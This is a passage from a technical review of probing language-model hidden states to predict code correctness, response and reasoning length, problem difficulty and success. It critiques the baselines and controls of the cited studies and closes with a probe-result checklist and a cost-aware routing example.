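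*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) did this with 444 coding tasks and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Di Cicco estimated the lines from the training data only, so the test data could not influence the correction. The probe on the original states had an AUROC of 0.881, and the one on the corrected states had 0.842. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and more flexible models of prompt length did no better.

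Most of the probe's accuracy therefore doesn't come from a linear effect of prompt length. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not remove the effects of difficulty or topic. Each task also had only one first attempt, so $\lambda$ is zero. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the probe uses other shortcuts.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to test whether a probe succeeds because of what the vectors contain or because the probe is powerful enough to memorise the answers. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus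 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about the vectors than the linear probe's.

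This method doesn't transfer directly to whole responses. A probe can use memorised tags on the test data because words recur, but each test prompt is usually new. If every prompt gets its own random label, even a very powerful probe will be at chance on new prompts, and the control will be uninformative. The random labels therefore have to be attached to something that recurs across prompts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a useful example. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could exploit position. One control measures how well a probe can do this by giving every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The original probes beat the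 shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they detect more than position.

The same design could test for difficulty by shuffling the correct and incorrect labels among responses to the same problem. This preserves each problem's success rate but breaks the link between each response and its label. Ordinary random labels would not help, because a probe that detects only difficulty has learned a real pattern and would easily pass that test.

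Selectivity is also a disputed measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task may be fairly trivial memorisation that doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting a language model scored 74.48% on the random tags. This made it the least selective probe compared by that measure, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Control tasks are best used to compare probes of different sizes, alongside a question-only baseline.

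### New datasets and repeated samples

A probe's transfer to a second dataset is weak evidence that it reads more than difficulty, because every dataset has easy and hard questions. A better test uses data in which difficulty isn't correlated with the attribute being probed. For response length, the data could include easy requests with long answers, such as listing all the countries in Africa, and hard riddles, which may have one-word answers.

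Repeated sampling is the most direct check. For a pre-generation probe, it provides a better label. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates from 50 responses per prompt for their smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, so a single lucky or unlucky response mattered less. For a probe on later states, repeated sampling makes the within-problem comparison possible. This comparison requires many samples, though, because a problem that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes no pairs. Kirin's 73 held-out pairs came from just 43 questions.

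### A checklist for probe results

1. Keep all responses to a problem, including shortened copies, in the same part of the data, and choose the layer and probe size without using the test set.
2. Compare a pre-generation probe with prompt length, word frequencies and a fine-tuned language model that reads the question.
3. For a probe on later states, also give the baseline the response text written so far, and check that this text doesn't already reveal the attribute.
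4. Sample several responses per prompt. For later states, report the within-problem score separately from the pooled one.
5. If the probe is nonlinear, test how well it learns random labels attached to something that recurs in the data.
6. Report the gain over the best baseline with a confidence interval that treats problems, not individual responses, as the independent cases, and decide beforehand how large a gain would matter.

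## Predicting response length before and during writing

### Why servers need length estimates

Engineers who run models on servers were the first to want length predictions. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and short responses may have to wait for the longest one to finish. Many systems also reserve memory for the longest response a request could produce, and most of that memory goes unused.

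The order of requests also affects how long they take to finish on average. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and a request that needs 1,000 tokens arrives just before one that needs 50. If the server handles them in order of arrival, they finish after 1,000 and 1,050 steps, an average of 1,025. If it takes the short one first, they finish after 50 and 1,050 steps, an average of 550.

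Zheng and colleagues (2023) prompted the model to state how long its response would be, and Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small language model to predict length from the prompt. Neither of these early methods read hidden states. Shahout and colleagues (2024) then built TRAIL, which predicts length from the hidden states of the model writing the response and updates the prediction as it writes. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also predicted the number of tokens remaining at each position, using nonlinear networks and 1,000 prompts. *OUTLETS* (2026), a more recent predictor for servers, calls an estimate made before writing "static" and one made during writing "dynamic".

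Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, use the hidden states of the whole prompt. At each prompt token $i$, they calculate the entropy $H_i$, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. They then average the hidden states $h_i$, giving more weight to uncertain positions:

$$h = \sum_i w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(H_i)}{\sum_j \exp(H_j)}$$

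A small predictor estimates the response's length from $h$. A dynamic version also uses the hidden states of the response so far and makes a new estimate at every token.

To test the method, Xie and colleagues built ForeLen, a benchmark of 23,556 prompts. About 93% are maths, science and coding questions sampled four times each during reinforcement learning, and the rest involve long documents or detailed instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the static method's average error over the three scenarios was 103 tokens, compared with 138 for TRAIL. When a server used the estimates to run short jobs first, long-document tasks took less than half as long to complete on average as they did with TRAIL, but throughput rose by only about 1%.

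These numbers are weak evidence of what the model represents. Xie and colleagues don't compare their errors with those of a constant guess, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the typical response length in each dataset. They also report good predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. Another model must have made those predictions from the prompt, so useful estimates don't require access to the hidden states of the model writing the response.

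Researchers disagree about how the methods rank. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the entropy-weighted method on Qwen2.5-7B. Its average error was 113 tokens, compared with 64 for a TRAIL-style predictor that read only the last prompt token. On chat prompts, the entropy-weighted method did slightly worse than guessing the same length every time. The researchers suspect that it gives most of the weight to a few early tokens, whose hidden states can't contain information about the rest of the prompt. But they were promoting a competing method, and both groups had to set up their rivals' methods themselves, so neither ranking is very reliable.

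### Estimating the total before the first token

Merzouk and colleagues tested how well a single weighted sum of a model's hidden states predicts response length, and compared it with simple baselines. Their probes read the hidden states of all layers, joined into one vector. One probe predicts the total length $T$ at the last token of the prompt, and the other predicts the number of tokens remaining, $r_t$, after each response token.

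They tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, on seven datasets. The table shows the first probe's error divided by the error of always guessing the median length, so a value below 1 means the probe beat that guess.

| Dataset | Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
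| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice with reasoning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | Long reasoning | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | Short factual questions | 0.76 | 0.69 | not run |
| Count | Count from 0 to *n* | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Countdown | Count down from *n* to 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The probe beats the constant guess everywhere, but on ordinary questions it removes only 12% to 43% of the error. Its very low errors on Countdown are less impressive than they look. A response that counts down from 250 starts with "250", so the model has to represent the number that determines the length to write the first token. Responses that count up start with "0" whatever their length, and the probe's errors on them are much higher. For both counting tasks, the training and test sets also cover the same 301 values of *n*, so the probe has been trained on every test question.

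On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, Merzouk and colleagues ran further checks that put the probe's error in context.

| Prediction of total length | Mean absolute error, in tokens | Share of the attainable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the dataset | 58.7 | 0% |
| Text features of the prompt | 50.5 | 34% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 42.3 | 69% |
| Median of other responses to the same problem | 34.8 | 100% |

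The last row gives an estimate of the best result possible from the pre-generation state, which is the same for every response to a given problem. Merzouk and colleagues calculated it by comparing the length of each of ten responses with the median of the other nine. The attainable improvement is therefore 58.7 − 34.8 = 23.9 tokens. The probe achieves 58.7 − 42.3 = 16.4 tokens of this, or 69%.

The text features are the prompt's length and word frequencies. These simple features improve on the constant guess by 8.2 tokens, half of the probe's gain. The other half isn't necessarily evidence of planning, because Merzouk and colleagues did not report a stronger text baseline, such as a fine-tuned language model.

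The 69% figure also depends on how the spread between responses is measured. The median of nine responses is a noisy estimate of the typical length, so 34.8 is somewhat too high. Comparing each response with the median of all ten gives 30.0, which is too low because that median includes the response being compared. With 30.0 as the limit, the probe's share falls to 57%, and the true share lies between 57% and 69%.

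### One prompt, many lengths

Responses to the same prompt vary in length on other tasks as well as maths. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on maths, coding, long-document and chat prompts. For a typical prompt, responses differed from their median length by 16 to 43 tokens on average, depending on the model and task. A few were far longer than the rest. Among six example prompts, the longest response was two to four times the median. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) found a similar long tail in 1,000 chat prompts with 100 responses each.

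This affects what a predictor should aim for. Let $L$ be the random length of a response to a given prompt, and suppose we raise our guess from $a$ to $a+1$. The error falls by one token if the response is longer than $a$, and rises by one otherwise. The expected change is therefore

$$P(L \le a) - P(L > a) = 2P(L \le a) - 1$$

The median length is the guess that minimises mean absolute error, because raising the guess reduces the error only while more than half of the responses are longer than it. The mean would be too high, because a few very long responses pull it up. Merzouk and colleagues trained their probes to minimise squared error, for which the mean is the best guess, but scored them by absolute error. Their probes might do slightly better if trained to minimise absolute error.

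Wang and colleagues trained a nonlinear predictor on the median length of 16 responses to each prompt instead of the length of a single response. With Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average error in predicting a prompt's median length from 66 to 61 tokens. Training on the whole distribution of lengths lowered it to 57.

Chat was by far the hardest task. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best predictor from Wang and colleagues missed the median length by 114 tokens, about twice the average spread between responses to one prompt. Most of this error must come from the predictor, because the median of 16 responses varies much less than a single response does. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the uncertain length of open-ended answers, but that can explain only a minor part of it. Chat prompts must therefore determine length more closely than the predictor could detect.

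### Updating the estimate while writing

The number of remaining tokens falls with every token the model writes, so any predictor that tracks progress through the response will do better than a constant guess. Merzouk and colleagues demonstrated this on GSM8K by training a probe on remaining counts shuffled within each response, so that it could learn at most each response's average remaining count. Its error was 67.6 tokens, only slightly better than the constant guess's 70.2, while the normal probe's error was 34.5. Most of the normal probe's advantage therefore comes from tracking position.

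A countdown from the estimate made at the end of the prompt is a fairer comparison, because it tracks position perfectly but uses no information from the text of the response. Each cell in the table gives the countdown's error, then the error of a probe that makes a new estimate at every token, both again divided by the error of a constant guess.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
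|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| MATH | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.77 | not run |
| Count | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.35 |
| Countdown | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.19 / 0.10 |

On ordinary questions, the new estimates are better than the countdown in 10 of the 14 cases and slightly worse in the other four, which are on MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts-1k. So hidden states during the response often contain information about its length that the pre-generation state lacked, but a linear probe cannot always use that information.

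Even where the new estimates are more accurate, the hidden states may contain no more information about length than the words already written, such as "so the final answer is". Merzouk and colleagues fitted their text features only to the prompt, so their results can't show whether the hidden states contain more.

In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, probes on single layers improved mainly in the middle third of the network and levelled off after that, although the probe that read all layers was still the best. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the average error was 86 tokens at layer 1, 70 at layer 12 and 74 at the last layer.

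Merzouk and colleagues excluded responses that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens from all their scores, because the true length of a cut-off response is unknown. With Llama-3.1-8B, this removed under 0.5% of the GSM8K test responses but 14% on MMLU-Pro, 16% on MATH and 31% on OpenThoughts-1k. Excluding these responses, which are the longest ones, narrows the range of lengths. This reduces the error of both the constant guess and the probe, so it isn't clear whether the exclusion raises or lowers the ratios. The results also don't show whether hidden states can be used to predict that a response will exceed the limit, which is the prediction most useful for a server. This gap matters even more for reasoning models, whose chains of thought are often far longer than 1,024 tokens.

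### Moving a probe to another dataset

If a probe finds a general signal of length, it should work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with their remaining-count probes, requiring the probe to beat a constant guess based on the new dataset's median. This standard is demanding because the probe had no opportunity to learn that median.

Probes trained on the counting tasks failed on ordinary questions in all 22 combinations of model and datasets. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the constant guess in 19 of 26 combinations when tested on other ordinary questions, and in 10 of 18 when tested on counting. Merzouk and colleagues summarise this as transfer from natural language to synthetic data but not the reverse. The results clearly support the lack of transfer from counting to ordinary questions, but probes transferred from ordinary questions to counting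 in little more than half of the combinations, and mostly beat the constant guess by small margins. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best transfer from ordinary questions to counting had an error 0.85 times that of the constant guess.

They suggest that a counting task ties length to a single feature of the prompt, so a probe can succeed by using any direction that correlates with that feature. Ordinary questions vary more, so the probe needs a direction that works across many kinds of prompt.

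The results within the counting tasks support this explanation. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on counting down had an error 1.56 times that of the constant guess when tested on counting up. The current number shows how much is left when the model counts down, but how much it has already written when it counts up. A probe that had only learned to read the current number in countdowns would therefore give almost exactly the wrong answer on counting up.

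### The jump at "Wait"

Models sometimes seem to finish an answer, write "Wait" and start again. Merzouk and colleagues looked at 55 such moments in Qwen3-4B's responses to GSM8K problems. At "Wait", the probe's estimate of the number of tokens remaining rose by 73 on average, and it rose in 95% of cases. At comparable positions in other responses, it fell by 0.7 tokens. None of the 7,938 different tokens in the responses produced a larger average rise.

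In one response, the probe's estimate of the remaining length was down to 7 tokens as the model completed its answer, and had risen to 71 by the following paragraph break. When the model wrote "Wait", the estimate correctly jumped, but only to 277, still far below the 802 tokens that remained. Before the jump, the probe gave little sign that the model was about to reconsider. Almost all of the 55 cases came from the quarter of responses on which the probe was least accurate.

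The model may be revising an internal estimate when it decides to do more work, or the probe may simply be responding to the word. In the training data, "Wait" tends to come when much of the response is still to be written. The hidden state at "Wait" also identifies the token, and a linear probe can give this information a positive weight, which raises its estimate every time the word appears. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule this out, because they matched positions by place in the response and by the size of the probe's errors, not by token.

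A better test would compare occurrences of "Wait" after which the model redoes the whole solution with occurrences after which it quickly confirms its answer. If the probe's estimate rose more in the first group, the word alone couldn't explain the difference, though the preceding text still might.

### Tokens already written

The number of tokens written so far is much easier to find in hidden states than the number remaining. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models shorten sentences, and trained a small nonlinear network to predict the position of each output token. The $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was usually above 0.95 for predictions from the output of the second layer's attention mechanism, and reached 0.99 in several models.

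Despite the paper's title, this count covers only the tokens already written, not those still to come. At the 50th token of a response, the count is 50 whether the response will stop at token 60 or token 600. It is unsurprising that the count appears so early in the network, since the model has access to all the earlier tokens and needs some sense of their order to process text. Telling the model how long the summary should be did not consistently raise the scores, which makes sense because the target length doesn't affect how many tokens the model has already written.

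In an experiment, the number of tokens remaining is easy to confuse with the current position in the response. If every response in a dataset had exactly 200 tokens, a probe could calculate the remaining count perfectly from position alone. The more similar the response lengths are, the more the probe can rely on position, which is why a countdown based only on position is an important baseline.

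### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the width of a line

Steering can change response length, but nobody has traced how a model would compute or use an estimate of its remaining tokens. Researchers do understand a related but much smaller task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text.

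In their main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line ends with "called" at character 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46 characters, so it fits. The word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line first. The model receives tokens, which don't state how many characters they contain, so it has to work out the count in several steps:

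1. **Counting the characters.** Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions, estimate the count in the first two layers. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of four characters, then correct for tokens that are unusually long or short.
2. **Comparing the count with the width.** The model represents the width of earlier lines at their line breaks. Other attention heads attend strongly to a line break when the current count is slightly below this width. Each head responds most at a different distance from the edge. One head alone would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but their sum distinguishes the two.
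3. **Checking the next word.** Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the expected next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

The evidence that the model uses these quantities is strong. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that represents the count with its average value for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Deleting that part substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list code changes, so the researchers predicted that inserting it would disrupt the line-break prediction. Inserting "@@" into the example diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction,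 even though the line stayed the same length.

The mechanism shows that a model can calculate its distance to a limit and act on it, but not that models do the same with whole responses. A model can infer the width of a line from the lines above it, but the text doesn't contain the length of an unfinished response unless the prompt specifies it.

The study also shows that linear probes can mislead. The model represents the character count along a curve that winds through about six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct without requiring very large numbers. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores a quantity along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first studied the task with probes and patching. They later realised that they had been probing for quantities that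 the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. The number of tokens remaining could be a similar mixture of position, topic and format, which a probe can combine into a good estimate even if the model never does.

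## Predicting how long a reasoning model will think

Reasoning models usually write more on harder problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning, averages about 3,400 reasoning tokens on a sample of MATH problems and solves 92% of them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it averages about 7,000 tokens and solves 34%. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who report these figures in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, propose that before writing anything, the model estimates how much reasoning a question needs, and that this estimate controls the length of its reasoning.

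A model could produce the same pattern without any such estimate by trying one approach after another and stopping when an answer passes its own check. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the model needs two attempts on average, and if each succeeds one time in ten, it needs ten. Harder problems would then get longer responses even if nothing in the model represented length beforehand.

### A linear probe at the start of thinking

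For the models that Sheng and colleagues tested, the prompt ends with a special token that opens the reasoning, so the hidden state at this token is the pre-generation state. At each layer, they trained a linear probe using Lasso regression, which chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_d |w_d|$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state for example $i$ and $y_i$ is the number of reasoning tokens. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10.

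They used a random 90% of the problems in MATH, which have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, for training and the other 10% for testing. The main experiments covered four R1-distilled Qwen models and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, with sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Correlations between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 and tended to be higher in later layers, whereas Dong and colleagues' length probes had done best in the middle layers. A further test on R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.85 in layers 25 to 30.

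A correlation of 0.84 means that the probe explains about 71% of the variance in length (0.84² ≈ 0.71). Its root-mean-square error is still about 54% of the error from always guessing the average length (√0.29 ≈ 0.54), so the pre-generation state supports a useful but rough estimate.

### A common direction for difficulty

Sheng and colleagues then looked for the form in which the model stores this estimate. They computed a difference-in-means vector between each harder level $i$ and level 1:

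$$r_{i \leftarrow 1} = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{h \in D_i} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{h \in D_1} h$$

Here $D_i$ is the set of pre-generation states, at one layer, for problems of level $i$. This gives four vectors per layer, for levels 2 to 5. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was around 0.99 at the layer where it was highest. In the Qwen-based models, the average stayed above 0.9 at the other layers. The vectors also got longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the additional reasoning tokens each level required. The researchers conclude that the model plans its reasoning length through the magnitude of a single "pre-allocation vector".

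All four vectors are computed by subtracting the same level-1 average, which makes them look more alike. If the five averages differed from a common centre by equally long, mutually perpendicular amounts, the vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. That is far below 0.99, so the shared baseline could explain the result only if level 1 were unusually far from all the others. The four vectors would then have similar lengths, but their lengths grow with difficulty. This is good evidence for a common direction, although differences between neighbouring levels would test it more cleanly. The agreement is weaker in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the level-5 vector has similarities of only 0.90 to 0.94 with the other three.

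It is less clear that this direction represents planned length. Sheng and colleagues built the vectors from difficulty labels, so the averages also include anything else that changes with difficulty, such as topic and wording. Vector length and token count both rise over the same four levels, so they could be roughly proportional only because both increase with difficulty.

A further check applies the length probe to the average of the four vectors and finds that it predicts a positive number of reasoning tokens at most layers. This adds little, because for any linear probe

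$$w \cdot r_{i \leftarrow 1} = \text{average predicted length at level } i - \text{average predicted length at level } 1$$

Any probe that predicts longer reasoning for harder levels must give a positive result here. The researchers' formula also adds the constant $b$, which has no clear meaning in a difference between two predictions because it cancels out. Their steering experiments give stronger evidence, since adding the vector during generation changed how long the models reasoned.

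### Separating difficulty from length

Sheng and colleagues do not report how well the five difficulty labels alone would predict length. The simplest such predictor guesses the average length for each problem's level. Its correlation with actual length would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the level averages and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance inside a level. For example, suppose that the levels are equally common and have average lengths of 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,500 and 5,500 tokens. If lengths inside each level have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, the labels alone give a correlation of 0.82, about the same as the probe. If the standard deviation is 2,000, they give only 0.58. The level averages therefore can't settle the question without the spread inside each level.

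Even if the difficulty labels scored low, difficulty could still be the explanation, because the labels are crude. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, calculated a finer measure of difficulty from the results of 32 models on 500 MATH problems. Its Spearman correlation with the official levels was only 0.42. A probe could therefore outperform the labels just by detecting difficulty more precisely than they record it.

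A better test would remove the effect of this finer measure from both the hidden states and the lengths, then check whether a probe can still predict length. Gjølbye and colleagues instead used linear regression to remove the effect of length from the hidden states and the difficulty scores, then trained probes to predict the remaining variation in difficulty. Their study covered competitive programming, maths and Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. They paired six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families.

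On the programming problems, the best probes explained 22% to 37% of the remaining variance in difficulty, depending on the reasoning model. Five simple features of the prompt, such as its word count, explained about 4%. The hidden states therefore contain information about difficulty beyond what length provides. But these scores come from hidden states during the response, when the text may already show that the model is struggling. Each score is also the best from many combinations of layer and position.

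At the last prompt token, the reasoning models had no consistent advantage over their counterparts on programming problems. Reasoning training apparently doesn't always make difficulty easier to read from the prompt. It could change how a model uses that information, or make the model more likely to continue when an attempt fails.

Another result from Gjølbye and colleagues shows how easily length can distort a measurement. They measured how directly the hidden state moves during reasoning by dividing the distance between its first and last values by the total distance travelled. Longer paths are almost automatically less direct, so reasoning models seemed to take less direct paths on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between directness and difficulty. After they corrected for length, the correlation was +0.41, compared with −0.04 for the instruction-tuned models.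 The size of this effect is uncertain because other ways of correcting for length ranked the models very differently.

### Difficult for whom?

If a model does estimate difficulty, it could be estimating how hard people find a problem, how hard other models find it, or how likely it is to fail itself. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, compared human ratings with ratings derived from models. Both kinds use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, test-taker $j$ solves question $i$ with probability

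$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is ability and $b_i$ is difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance.

Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes to predict problem difficulty in 60 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each dataset. The best Spearman correlation was 0.88 for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), whose difficulty ratings come from students' results. It was 0.81 for Codeforces programming problems, which also have human ratings, and 0.58 for GSM8K, a maths dataset rated by language models. The lowest AMC correlation for any model was 0.82, which is still higher than the best for GSM8K.

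The datasets also contain different problems, so the comparison doesn't show that the source of the ratings causes this gap. GSM8K's grade-school problems may cover a narrower range of difficulty, which would tend to lower the correlation. Lugoloobi and Russell also found that probes work slightly better on larger models. According to the curve they fitted to the AMC scores, making a model ten times larger moves the correlation only about a tenth of the way from its current value to 1.

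They also tracked the probes while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on a MATH test from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes decoded human difficulty ratings as well as before or better, but their scores for the model-derived ratings fell by up to half in the early and middle layers. They suggest that ratings based on models' results become misaligned as a model improves. This is plausible, since problems that other models failed may no longer be hard for the improved model, but the evidence for this model comes from a single training run.

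Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided the problem of different datasets by predicting two kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems: the human rating and the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. The table gives Spearman correlations for linear probes and for the TF-IDF word-frequency baseline. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with three settings for how much it reasons.

| Model | Human rating, probe | Human rating, TF-IDF | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, TF-IDF |
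|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The probe predicts human difficulty ratings more accurately than the model's own success rate, but much of human difficulty is already apparent from the wording. The hidden states add more to the text baseline for the model's success rate, where the probe improves on TF-IDF by 0.15 to 0.19, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 for human ratings.

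The labels also differ in quality. The human ratings draw on many students' results, while each success rate for GPT-OSS-20B comes from five attempts, so it can take only six values. As the model improves, it solves more problems on all five attempts, which ties their success rates. Ties and noisy labels limit the correlation any probe can reach, so they may explain part of the decline from 0.58 to 0.40.

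### Success is harder to predict at higher reasoning budgets

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer among five attempts would be correct. Averaged over three maths datasets, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the model's state before it starts generating. The results for individual datasets, including AMC, which was not part of that average, make this conclusion less certain.

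| Dataset | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high | Accuracy, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 60% to 84% |
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 87% to 92% |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 90% to 94% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 40% to 93% |

AIME 2025, a harder competition, has only 30 problems. At the high setting, the model got two of them wrong, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on how the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, and the probe doesn't weaken on MATH. The AMC result is much better evidence for a decline because it comes from 2,975 test problems.

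The same two AIME failures affect another of the paper's findings. At the high setting, a nonlinear probe averaged 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64, which the researchers take as a sign that the information is still present in a less linear form. The nonlinear probe scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear one on MATH and GSM8K.

A decline wouldn't be surprising if the model works things out as it reasons. With a low budget, success depends mostly on whether the problem is easy for the model. A higher budget lets the model recover from a bad start, so the result depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which the pre-generation state can't contain. Results from two related models fit this explanation, with an AUROC on MATH of 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.74 for the R1-distilled version.

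The length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, in contrast, follows human difficulty more closely as the budget increases. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' results, longer reasoning also goes with lower success, and this relationship becomes stronger at higher budgets too. Length therefore tracks both human difficulty and the model's own chance of failure, although they conclude that it reflects the first rather than the second. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether, among problems the model solves on every attempt, it still writes more on those that people find harder.

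If it does, the result would fit a model that learned from human text which problems look hard and reasons longer on them, whether or not it needs to. This would also explain how Sheng and colleagues' probe could predict length well even in a model whose success is hard to predict.

### Choosing a model before it answers

Success probes have a practical use even if nobody knows what kind of difficulty they detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them for routing, which means sending each question to the model that offers the best balance of accuracy and cost. For a question $x$, their router chooses the model $i$ with the highest value of

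$$\hat p_i(x) - \lambda \hat c_i$$

where $\hat p_i(x)$ is the probe's estimate that model $i$ will succeed, $\hat c_i$ is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their chances of success are 90% and 95%, the cheap model wins by 0.88 to 0.75. On a harder question with chances of 30% and 80%, the expensive one wins by 0.60 to 0.28.

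The router chose between Qwen2.5-Math-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. The table compares the router with the most expensive option and with a cheaper fixed choice. Costs cover the whole test set at a commercial provider's prices.

| Dataset | GPT-OSS-20B, high | Cheaper fixed choice | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.0%, $40.00 | GPT-OSS-20B, medium: 91.4%, $11.78 | 92.1%, $12.56 |
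| AIME 2025 | 93.3%, $1.74 | GPT-OSS-20B, medium: 83.3%, $0.49 | 93.3%, $1.13 |
| GSM8K | 94.4%, $2.14 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 94.5%, $0.43 | 94.5%, $0.47 |

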